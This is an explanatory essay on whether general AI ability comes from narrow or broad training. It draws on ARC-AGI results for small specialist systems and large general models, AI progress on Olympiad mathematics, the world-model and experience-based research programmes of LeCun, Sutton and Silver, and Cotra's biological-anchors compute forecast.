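In June 2025 Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million parameters. Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 and credited a brain-inspired architecture in which a slow planning module works with a fast module that handles details. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured 32% on the test's hidden puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how the foundation then varied the parts of the system.

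The two modules mattered little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, without any tuning, came within about five percentage points. A loop that feeds the model's answer back in for improvement helped much more. One round of improvement raised the score by 13 points, and using eight passes instead of one doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from using the loop during training rather than during the test.

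The training data mattered most. Sapient had trained HRM on the worked examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 test puzzles, but not on the answers to the test grids. When ARC Prize trained on those 400 puzzles alone, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. The other 560 puzzles, which should have taught skills that carry over, therefore contributed about a quarter of the score. When HRM answers, it receives a grid and the puzzle's identification number, but not the worked examples. It can only use numbers that appeared in training, so a new puzzle requires new training.

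*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. The model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes in numerical form, and revises both up to 16 times. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, beating several leading language models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.0% and 4.9%.

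The smaller network did better on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles with 1,000 training examples. The two-layer version solved 87.4% and a four-layer version 79.5%, probably because the larger network overfitted, meaning that it learned details peculiar to its training examples. The best design also depended on the task. Replacing attention with a simpler component raised the Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4%, but the resulting network solved none of the mazes in another test, while the one with attention solved 85.3%. An inductive bias that greatly improves a specialist's results on one kind of problem can make it fail completely on another.

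Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much the model depends on the identification number supplied with each puzzle. With the correct numbers it solved 40% of the puzzles, and with blank or random numbers it solved none. They suggest that each number works like a key that retrieves a stored program for that puzzle. Voting also helped. The full procedure makes 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, for example by rotating it or swapping colours, and takes the most common answer. With a single copy, accuracy fell to 29.25%. Later rounds of revising the answer added little, since accuracy was already 38.25% after the first round.

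All this makes the trained networks look even narrower than they do from their scores alone. Yet the training procedure found a rule from two or three examples, which is roughly the ability Chollet wants to measure. As with AlphaZero, the learning procedure is the general part, rather than the network it produces.

### Learning from a single puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, took this to its limit. Their system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and starts afresh on every puzzle, with no other training data at all. It looks for the shortest complete description of the puzzle. Listing three output grids of ten by ten cells, for example, takes

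3 × 100 × log₂ 10 ≈ 997 bits

If a rule that produces all three takes 150 bits, the rule is the better description, and it also gives an answer for the test grid. This is a practical method related to Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each with an ordinary graphics card. It solved 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

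Liao and Gu's result is striking because their method learns from only one puzzle at a time, and it is about the clearest example of what an inductive bias can do when data are scarce. They present short descriptions as an alternative to pretraining as a route to intelligence. That claim goes further than their result, because the method failed on four puzzles in five and they applied it only to coloured grids, with an architecture whose built-in symmetries suit them.

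AlexNot uses no neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes it as an experiment to find out what deep learning lacks. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, changing and recombining the better ones, with help from hand-written detectors for features such as shapes and movement. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about the same as the third-placed team in the 2025 contest scored on the private ones. It used 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle. Combined with the 2025 winner, a neural system that had scored 24%, it reached 31.53%, so the two evidently solve somewhat different puzzles. Case and Danger also adapted the method to find equations from noisy measurements in physics and biology. This is modest evidence that the approach extends beyond grid puzzles,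 though it needed a separate version of the program.

The table compares these systems with general models. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so small differences mean little.

| System | Parameters | Learned from | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | Examples from puzzles, including the test puzzles | 32 | 2 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | Examples from puzzles, including the test puzzles | 44.6 | 7.8 |
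| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle it is solving | 20 | 4 |
| AlexNot | None | The puzzle it is solving | Not given | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 671 billion | Broad text, then RL | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Undisclosed | Broad data, then RL | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | Undisclosed | Broad data, then RL | 98.5 | 95.8 |

Starting from a language model doesn't guarantee that narrow training will generalise. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small pretrained models on puzzles generated by programs, each of which can produce endless variations of one rule. Over more than 1,000 runs, the models often did well on new puzzles like those in training, but accuracy dropped sharply when the rule stayed the same and the grids became larger or smaller. A person who had learned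 a rule such as stacking coloured bars would hardly notice that change. Increasing the number of kinds of rule in training from 60 to 193 brought only uneven gains, which suggests that broader training doesn't automatically help.

### General models catch up

Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, even as developers made them far larger. Progress came in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. Base models without the reasoning stage still scored poorly on the test in March 2026. This counts against the simplest version of the scale position, that more pretraining is enough.

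Specialised and general systems briefly scored about the same on the ARC-AGI tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists May 2025 scores on ARC-AGI-1 of 56% for the ARChitects, a contest team with a purpose-built system, and 53% for o3, a general model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, they scored 2.5% and 3%, which the test's makers regarded as little better than noise. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and general models from Google and Anthropic were within a few points.

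It is less certain that these models are generalists on this test. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train it on the successful reasoning. Millions of repetitions would cover the possible puzzles so densely that few of the hidden ones would be really new. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that something like this has happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, by accident or design. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 wrote that the number 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. This is the standard ARC-AGI colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't name the test. The model's training data must have included such puzzles, but they could have come from public files on the web, so the slip doesn't show that Google trained on them deliberately.

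Chollet and colleagues conclude from the progress of reasoning models that these models can reliably master a task if pretraining covered enough knowledge about it and a program can check the answers. They think human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way. They may be overstating the difference, since chess masters lose most of their advantage when the pieces are in unfamiliar arrangements. But their two conditions fit mathematics and programming well, the fields where developers have used RL most heavily.

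### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 makes preparation harder by replacing puzzles with small games. Each is played on a 64-by-64 grid, using a few keys and clicks on cells. Players aren't told the rules or the goal. The designers made the 110 hidden games to be unlike the 25 public ones. They also compared new games with old ones, and treated two as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of separate solutions.

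The score rewards learning with few actions. If a typical successful human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a small capped bonus for beating the human figure. Taking twice as many actions as the person gives 25%, and taking ten times as many gives 1%. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

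In March 2026 the best general model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. People could solve every game, though not everyone solved each one. The designers kept a game if at least two of ten testers completed it. By November the results were very different, as the table of scores on hidden games shows. The standard-set-up figures for the two November models come from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

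| Model | Date | Standard set-up (%) | Adapted set-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5 | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79 | 97.7 |

ARC Prize's list doesn't show which set-up produced Fable's 97.7%, but the large gap from 79% suggests it was the adapted one. If so, Fable leads with one set-up and GPT-6.2 Astra with the other, so even the ranking depends on the software around the model.

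The two set-ups differ in what a model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that after every move, the official set-up discarded the private reasoning a model had written before acting. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a partial record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest material with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

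ARC Prize now reports results for two set-ups. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write, while the adapted one preserves hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up, depending on how much it reasoned, and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted one, even with the reasoning setting at "none". For this model, losing track of the game seems to have been the main obstacle.

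The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, responding to OpenAI's results for Sol, ruled out software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. By that standard, the adapted score of 99.9% is legitimate for a general system. Software written for the games doesn't meet the standard, and in one case its benefit didn't carry over between two games in the same test. The program raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on the other the model scored 0% with or without it.

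In the adapted set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Astra condensed the games into rules and plans in its notes, using a shorthand it invented as it played. One note recorded the turn, the player's position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing. These notes look very much like the world model that Richens and colleagues proved a competent agent with long-term goals must contain.

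ARC Prize doesn't say in its account of Astra whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games. Because the test games are hidden, Astra is unlikely to have memorised them, but a developer could generate thousands of small games that come without instructions and train a model to explore them. This would be training on a family of tasks, as with XLand, and success would then show generalisation within that family. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

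The efficiency measure is also incomplete, because it counts actions in the game but not computation or what the player learned beforehand. A language model has read far more than any person. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. By Chollet's definition, then, Astra has matched people in one kind of efficiency but not in others.

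### Specialists built from generalists

ARC Prize also runs contests in which teams must use limited hardware with no internet connection. These contests favour specialised systems. The 2025 winner used a model with 4 billion parameters, large amounts of artificial puzzle data and further training on each test puzzle, and scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and that the best reached 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

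Many of the leading entries of 2026 started from general models that anyone can download. The top three teams at the contest's halfway stage in June all used such models, from Alibaba or Google, with about 30 billion parameters. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which came first, let its model write its own code for each game and found that hand-made tools made it worse. The third-placed team had built software to compare several possible moves, but got its best result with that software switched off. These results are some evidence for Sutton's bitter lesson, since the general models did better when they relied less on the teams' own ideas about the games.

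Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, attributes his system's results to many design and training choices working together, including RL in some submissions, rather than to any single one. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It runs a compressed general model from Alibaba with 176 billion parameters. On ARC-AGI-2, separate agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. Frieder doesn't train any weights on the test games, so an agent learns a game only through these files and the text in its context.

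HRM and the Tiny Recursive Model learned only from puzzles, whereas these entries add specialised software, and sometimes specialised training, to a model that already has broad knowledge. The entries' success suggests that a broad model is now the best starting point for a specialised system, even on a test designed to require no knowledge of the world. It is not evidence for training on narrow data alone.

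### From the Olympiad to open problems

Mathematics went through a similar change. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combined a language model, trained from scratch on 100 million artificial geometry examples, with a program that makes logical deductions. When the deductions run out, the language model suggests a new point or line to add to the diagram. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to proofs. It writes them in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check each step, and is rewarded for a valid proof as AlphaZero was for a win. The objective is as narrow as in Go, and the reward is as reliable because no grader has to judge whether an argument sounds convincing.

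AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems from the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, earning 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind had used its general Gemini model in building both systems, so neither was a pure specialist. Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof's training, and the improved AlphaGeometry's language model was based on Gemini.

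A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, for 35 points and a gold-medal score. They read the problems in English, wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. OpenAI said its result came from general-purpose RL and more computation at the time of use, not from task-specific methods. Google said it had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. The problems change every year, so the scores don't measure exactly how much better the later models were. But the later models used neither the translation nor the separate geometry program.

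By 2026 general models were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model its customers use in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, solved the cycle double cover conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any single link is cut has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Sol also completed *Pokémon FireRed* and a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the end of its training data. Yet it scored only 7.8% on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3 in the official set-up, partly because of how the test handled the model's memory.

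Sol's successor did even better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve open problems. OpenAI credits its work on pretraining, RL and alignment, but that list covers almost everything a developer does and doesn't show how much of the RL consisted of mathematics. If the share was large, Astra may be a specialist in mathematics and in many other things at once, which is how Ng describes current models.

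### What each kind of win proves

When a specialist succeeds at a task, it proves that the task doesn't require broad training. After a network with 7 million parameters reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1, the same score from a language model could no longer count as a sign of general intelligence. Test makers have therefore responded to each specialist's success by moving towards problems that are harder to prepare for.

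A specialist's win on its own task doesn't support the idea that narrow training leads to general ability, because that idea is about what the system can do on other tasks. AlphaZero's networks can't take in another kind of problem, and HRM can't attempt even a new grid puzzle without more training. So results from specialists have not really tested the strongest version of the narrow claim. A proper test would train a network on Go alone, in a format that also allows text or pictures, and then measure how quickly it learns something unrelated compared with an untrained network. Lee and colleagues came close to this with their grid experiments. They found a small head start in learning language, but their training data was far more varied than a single game.

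A generalist's win shows that one system can have a skill alongside many others, and that the task doesn't need a purpose-built design. It shows less about why the system won, because a general model's training can include everything a specialist would have practised. The evidence is stronger when the task is newer than the model and unlike anything its developers prepared for. Astra's results on hidden games and Sol's in *Slay the Spire 2* partly meet that standard. To attribute such results to the breadth of the training data, developers would have to train a second model with the same architecture and computation but much less varied data, and test it on the same games.

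## Research programmes that bet on a new architecture or on learning from experience

Three well-known researchers think the leading models take the wrong approach, and each has founded a company to try another. Yann LeCun wants AI to use video and other sensory data to learn how the physical world behaves. Richard Sutton wants agents that never stop learning. David Silver wants to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, through reinforcement learning without human data. LeCun's and Silver's companies have each raised about $1 billion, but investors' confidence is not evidence that the plans will work.

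### Predicting embeddings instead of pixels

A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess things that nobody can know, such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022, instead turns each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the scene, and predicts the next embedding. The embedding can leave out unpredictable details such as the movement of the leaves. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes the advantage of a JEPA as not needing to use capacity on changing light or shifting backgrounds. In *The Annotated JEPA*, Litman (2026) explains that LeCun prefers images and video to text because language is already highly compressed, and predicting it means modelling how people communicate rather than how objects move.

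*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) sets out a version for robots. An encoder E takes in an observation o, and a predictor P takes the resulting embedding and an action a. Training adjusts both to reduce, on average over recorded data,

‖P(E(oₖ), aₖ) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

The first term is the gap between the predicted embedding and the embedding of what the robot observed next. With this term alone, the encoder could give every observation the embedding (0, 0), and the predictor would never be wrong. Researchers call this useless solution collapse. The second term prevents it by penalising embeddings that aren't spread out.

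The robot can then use the trained model to plan. Suppose the embedding held only the position of a cup, and the goal was to have it at (3, 1). If the model predicts that one series of movements will leave the cup at (2, 1) and another will leave it at (0, 1), the squared distances from the goal are 1 and 9, so the robot starts on the first series. A real planner typically scores many random series this way, keeps the best, scores variations on those and repeats. The robot can plan for a new goal without further training, as long as the embedding can describe that goal.

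Meta, where LeCun used to work, trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories could then pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the model takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, against about 4 minutes for a comparable model that generates pixels. Sixteen seconds is still too slow for most jobs. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, present a much smaller JEPA, with 15 million parameters, that trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained models and does about as well on a range of simulated control tasks.

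Other researchers are making JEPAs bigger and training them on more varied data. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes predictors with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 2.87 million recorded movements from 12 kinds of robot, and fits scaling laws to the results. *LeWAM* (2026) combines a JEPA with a component that proposes actions, so the robot can act at once or plan first. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies the approach to driving. Work on this architecture is therefore also coming to depend on scale and breadth of data, though all these systems still specialise in controlling movement.

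### The argument from robots and cars

LeCun left Meta after 12 years to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He has long pointed out that chatbots pass law exams, but no robot can clear a table and load a dishwasher as well as a ten-year-old, and no car can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can.

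He has also put the child's advantage in numbers. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, gets 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Counted in bytes, children don't learn from much less data than models do, although they hear thousands of times fewer words. This weakens the argument that children's apparent efficiency calls for a new architecture, and strengthens the case for training models on a wider range of sensory data.

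The byte count is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Children born blind develop general intelligence with far less sensory data. They still touch things and move around, so physical experience may matter even if the amount of visual data doesn't. The teenager who learns to drive in twenty hours has already spent 17 years learning how objects move, so the lessons are more like fine-tuning than training from scratch.

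There is now good evidence against the strong form of LeCun's argument. Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars for years. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence used a transformer pretrained on images and text to train a robot, which then tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. The more homes it had trained in, the better it did in new ones, and after about 100 it came close to a model trained in the test homes themselves. These systems still make mistakes and need much more practice than a person, so the gap in learning efficiency remains. But they show that present architectures can learn to act in the physical world, and the robot's results illustrate the benefit of varied training data.

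Language models can evidently form world models too. The theorem by Richens and colleagues applies to agents of any architecture, and GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games looked much like a world model. Those games are simple grids, though, so modelling them is little evidence that a language model can model physical objects such as crockery.

蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, reports a 2024 study that supports LeCun's view. Researchers trained a language model on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave sensible routes but did badly when a detour was needed, as though it had learned lists of turns but not a map of the city. The narrow data may explain this failure as much as the architecture does, since the model was trained on nothing else.

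The same robot may end up using both approaches. *Vision-Predictor-Action* describes JEPA-VLA, a method that feeds a JEPA's video features into existing robot models because ordinary image features contain too little information about how scenes change. That weakness fits LeCun's criticism of those models, but the method makes JEPA part of a system he hoped it would replace.

### An agent that sets its own problems

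Sutton's design is called OaK, for options and knowledge. What goes in is a stream of observations and a single number, the reward. What comes out is actions. The agent starts with no knowledge of any particular world and no human examples to copy. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* summarises how it is supposed to build up abstract ideas in five steps, and *The Era of Experience* (2025), a set of notes on a talk, illustrates them with a door:

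1. The agent constructs a feature, a description of its situation such as "the door is open".
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature true.
3. It practises until it has an option, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop.
4. It learns what the option leads to: opening the door gives access to the hallway.
5. It plans with the option as a single step, without working out each movement of the hand.

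New features can build on old ones, so the agent could in principle move from opening doors to finding its way around a city.

Skills like these would help with the problem of rare rewards. In the earlier example of 40 correct choices in a row, an agent with four skills that each take ten steps would have to consider only 4⁴ = 256 sequences of skills, instead of about 1.1 trillion sequences of single choices. This helps only if one of the 256 reaches the reward, which depends heavily on which features the agent chooses to pursue. Sutton compares this pursuit to a baby going from one toy to the next, trying to make each do something again.

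OaK's overall objective is as narrow as AlphaZero's, but the agent creates many smaller objectives as it goes. If the design works, the agent would supply some of the variety that developers now put into training. This would answer only half of the argument for breadth. The agent would still need a varied environment, because an agent shut in an empty room could set itself many subproblems without learning about the world outside.

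### Networks that lose the ability to learn

OaK has to keep learning for as long as it runs, and neural networks are bad at this in two ways. Training on new material overwrites what a network learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The network also gradually becomes unable to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Developers avoid both problems by freezing a model's weights before release.

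Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, measured the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained image classifiers on one easy task after another, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, the simplest kind, even though the tasks had not become harder.

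They also used a standard RL method to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. With constant floor friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every time. This is a problem for the idea that optimising one narrow goal hard enough leads to generality, because the agent lost even the narrow skill as training continued.

Dohare and colleagues traced the decline to units in the network that had become inactive or had come to duplicate one another. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary gradient descent plus a small amount of replacement. It keeps a running score *u* of how much each unit contributes:

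u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here *h* is the unit's output and the sum is the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often, the method picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't immediately change the network's output. It doesn't replace new units for a while. In one experiment with 512 units in the last layer, the method replaced about one of them every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept learning through 5,000 image tasks, and the simulated robot kept improving for all 50 million steps when the method also kept the network's weights small.

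Sutton now says that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The published experiments don't show this. In the experiment that introduced new kinds of image in stages, Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old kinds so that forgetting would not affect the result. They also note that a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much.

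OaK offers another possible remedy by giving each weight its own step size, which the agent adjusts as it learns. Ordinary training usually uses one step size η to control how fast all the weights change. With separate step sizes, weights that hold settled knowledge could change slowly while others adapt.

### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed justify this with the big world hypothesis. Amii (2023), an institute in Alberta, summarises Javed's version as saying that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to behave. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton gave the example of other people, whose minds nobody can model completely because they are as complex as one's own. If an agent must always rely on approximations, it does better to keep revising them for its current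 situation than to settle on one set for everything.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the idea by treating the agent as a program that runs inside its environment. Such an agent is always smaller than its world, so it still needs to adapt however much capacity it gains.

The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't follow that an agent must change its weights to adapt. GPT-6 Astra learned new games by writing notes while its weights stayed fixed. Over months or years, notes may be a poor substitute for changing the weights. An employee, for example, would change how they think in that time, as well as what they can look up. Continual learning would matter most over such long periods, which a test of a few hours is least suited to assess.

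In July 2026 Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to pursue these ideas. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) reports that the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and that its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Learning without stored data is harder, because developers usually preserve a model's old knowledge by training it on old and new examples together.

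Sutton told the MIT audience that "we don't have it yet" when speaking of reliable continual learning, and that this is the main reason he can't show large examples of OaK, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Agents also need a way to generate new features from old ones. So there are results for some components of OaK but none for the whole design. In Shanghai two months later, Sutton said AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, as 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

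### Superintelligence without human data

Silver and Sutton argue in their 2025 paper on the "era of experience" that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't take it far beyond human ability. For example, a system trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They say an agent has to act, observe what happens and correct itself to get past the errors of the people it learned from.

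In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton call for agents that live through long streams of experience, act directly on the world and learn from the measured effects of their actions. These agents need not reason like humans. A health assistant, for example, could receive rewards based on its user's heart rate, sleep and activity. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error.

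AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human examples, but weaker evidence that a system can do without them, because it first learned from people's proofs. The leading general models also improved greatly through RL, but only after pretraining on human text. Patel suggested to Sutton that imitation could provide such a starting point. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a model that has learned only what a person would say or do has no knowledge of what would happen.

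Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, takes the stricter approach. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion and is committed to RL. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company's planned products as "superlearners". Like AlphaZero, they would take in observations and reward from an environment and output actions. By late 2026 the company's public record consisted of funding, hires and a contract for chips, so the case for its approach still rests on DeepMind's earlier systems.

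Those systems give mixed evidence on whether agents can learn from experience alone. AlphaZero mastered Go without any human games. AlphaStar, on which Silver and three of the new hires worked, reached the top level in the video game *StarCraft II*, where a player can choose among some 10²⁶ actions at each step. Its agents first learned from recordings of human games, because random play would almost never have found a sensible strategy. The real world offers even more choices than *StarCraft*, so agents learning there may face the same problem.

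### Where the variety would come from

A learner without human data still needs varied experience. Self-play supplies ever stronger opponents but only one set of rules. Simulators can offer many worlds, as XLand did, but those worlds contain only what their designers thought to include. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is vastly more complex than any simulator.

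The real world offers ample variety, but gathering experience there is slow. A robot that acted once a second would need 92 years to match the 2.9 billion positions in AlphaZero's training, and a fleet of 1,000 robots would need about 34 days. A rich company might be able to run such a fleet, but AlphaZero used that much practice to learn one board game with perfectly clear rules.

Agents can gather experience much faster on computers, by writing programs, proving theorems or using websites. People made nearly everything agents would encounter there. An agent that learned by trial and error on the internet would therefore get much of its breadth from human culture, as a child does, even though it would not be copying human answers.

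### What the labels leave out

The research plans of LeCun, Sutton and Silver can be sorted by what is narrow in each. The result differs from how people describe them, with LeCun betting on architecture and Sutton and Silver betting on experience.

| Programme | Objective | Data or environment | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Narrow: predict the next embedding | Broad: video and robot recordings | Yes, but little or no text |
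| OaK | Narrow overall reward, with many subproblems | As broad as the world the agent works in | None |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Narrow: earn reward | As broad as the environments it uses | None |

None of the three proposes to reach general intelligence from narrow data in a narrow environment. Sutton and Silver reject human data, but Sutton's big world hypothesis is among the strongest statements of how varied the world is. OaK is also an architecture, so Sutton is betting on design at least as much as LeCun is. LeCun wants both a new architecture and a wider range of senses. If a JEPA succeeded where language models had failed, someone would still have to train a different architecture on the same video to find out which change was responsible.

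LeCun and Sutton both think an intelligent agent needs a world model, but they also disagree about what it should contain. According to 胡, Sutton thinks that treating world models as simulators of low-level physics is extremely narrow, and that a model should be able to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" LeCun starts from physical events, such as a falling glass, that a child understands before learning to read. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told 蒋's source that "world model" has come to mean whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce intelligence that generalises.

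## How AI forecasts depend on the answer

Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive has to assume something about how a system becomes general, even if they don't state it. If skills learned from short, cheap exercises carry over to long, difficult work, a general system will cost far less to train than if it has to practise that work directly.

### What a general system might cost to train

The best-known forecast of the early 2020s put this assumption into a formula. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), roughly a model that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. The formula is

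training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. F is the computation the model uses for each second of thinking at human speed, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs. H is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. This feedback comes almost at once when a model predicts words, but it might take years when a model runs a company.

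Cotra's example is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. It has 3 billion parameters and uses 10¹¹ FLOP a second, and each training example is an hour of play. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, it needs about 65 billion examples and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which Cotra estimated would cost about $200 million. If one second of play were enough to recognise an improvement, the cost under the same formula would be about $65,000.

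For transformative AI, Cotra compared six hypotheses, most of them based on the human brain.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | Roughly brain-scale network, about 32 seconds per example | 10³¹ |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, years per example | 3 × 10³³ |
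| Medium horizon | Roughly brain-scale network, about 9 hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | Roughly brain-scale network, about a year per example | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

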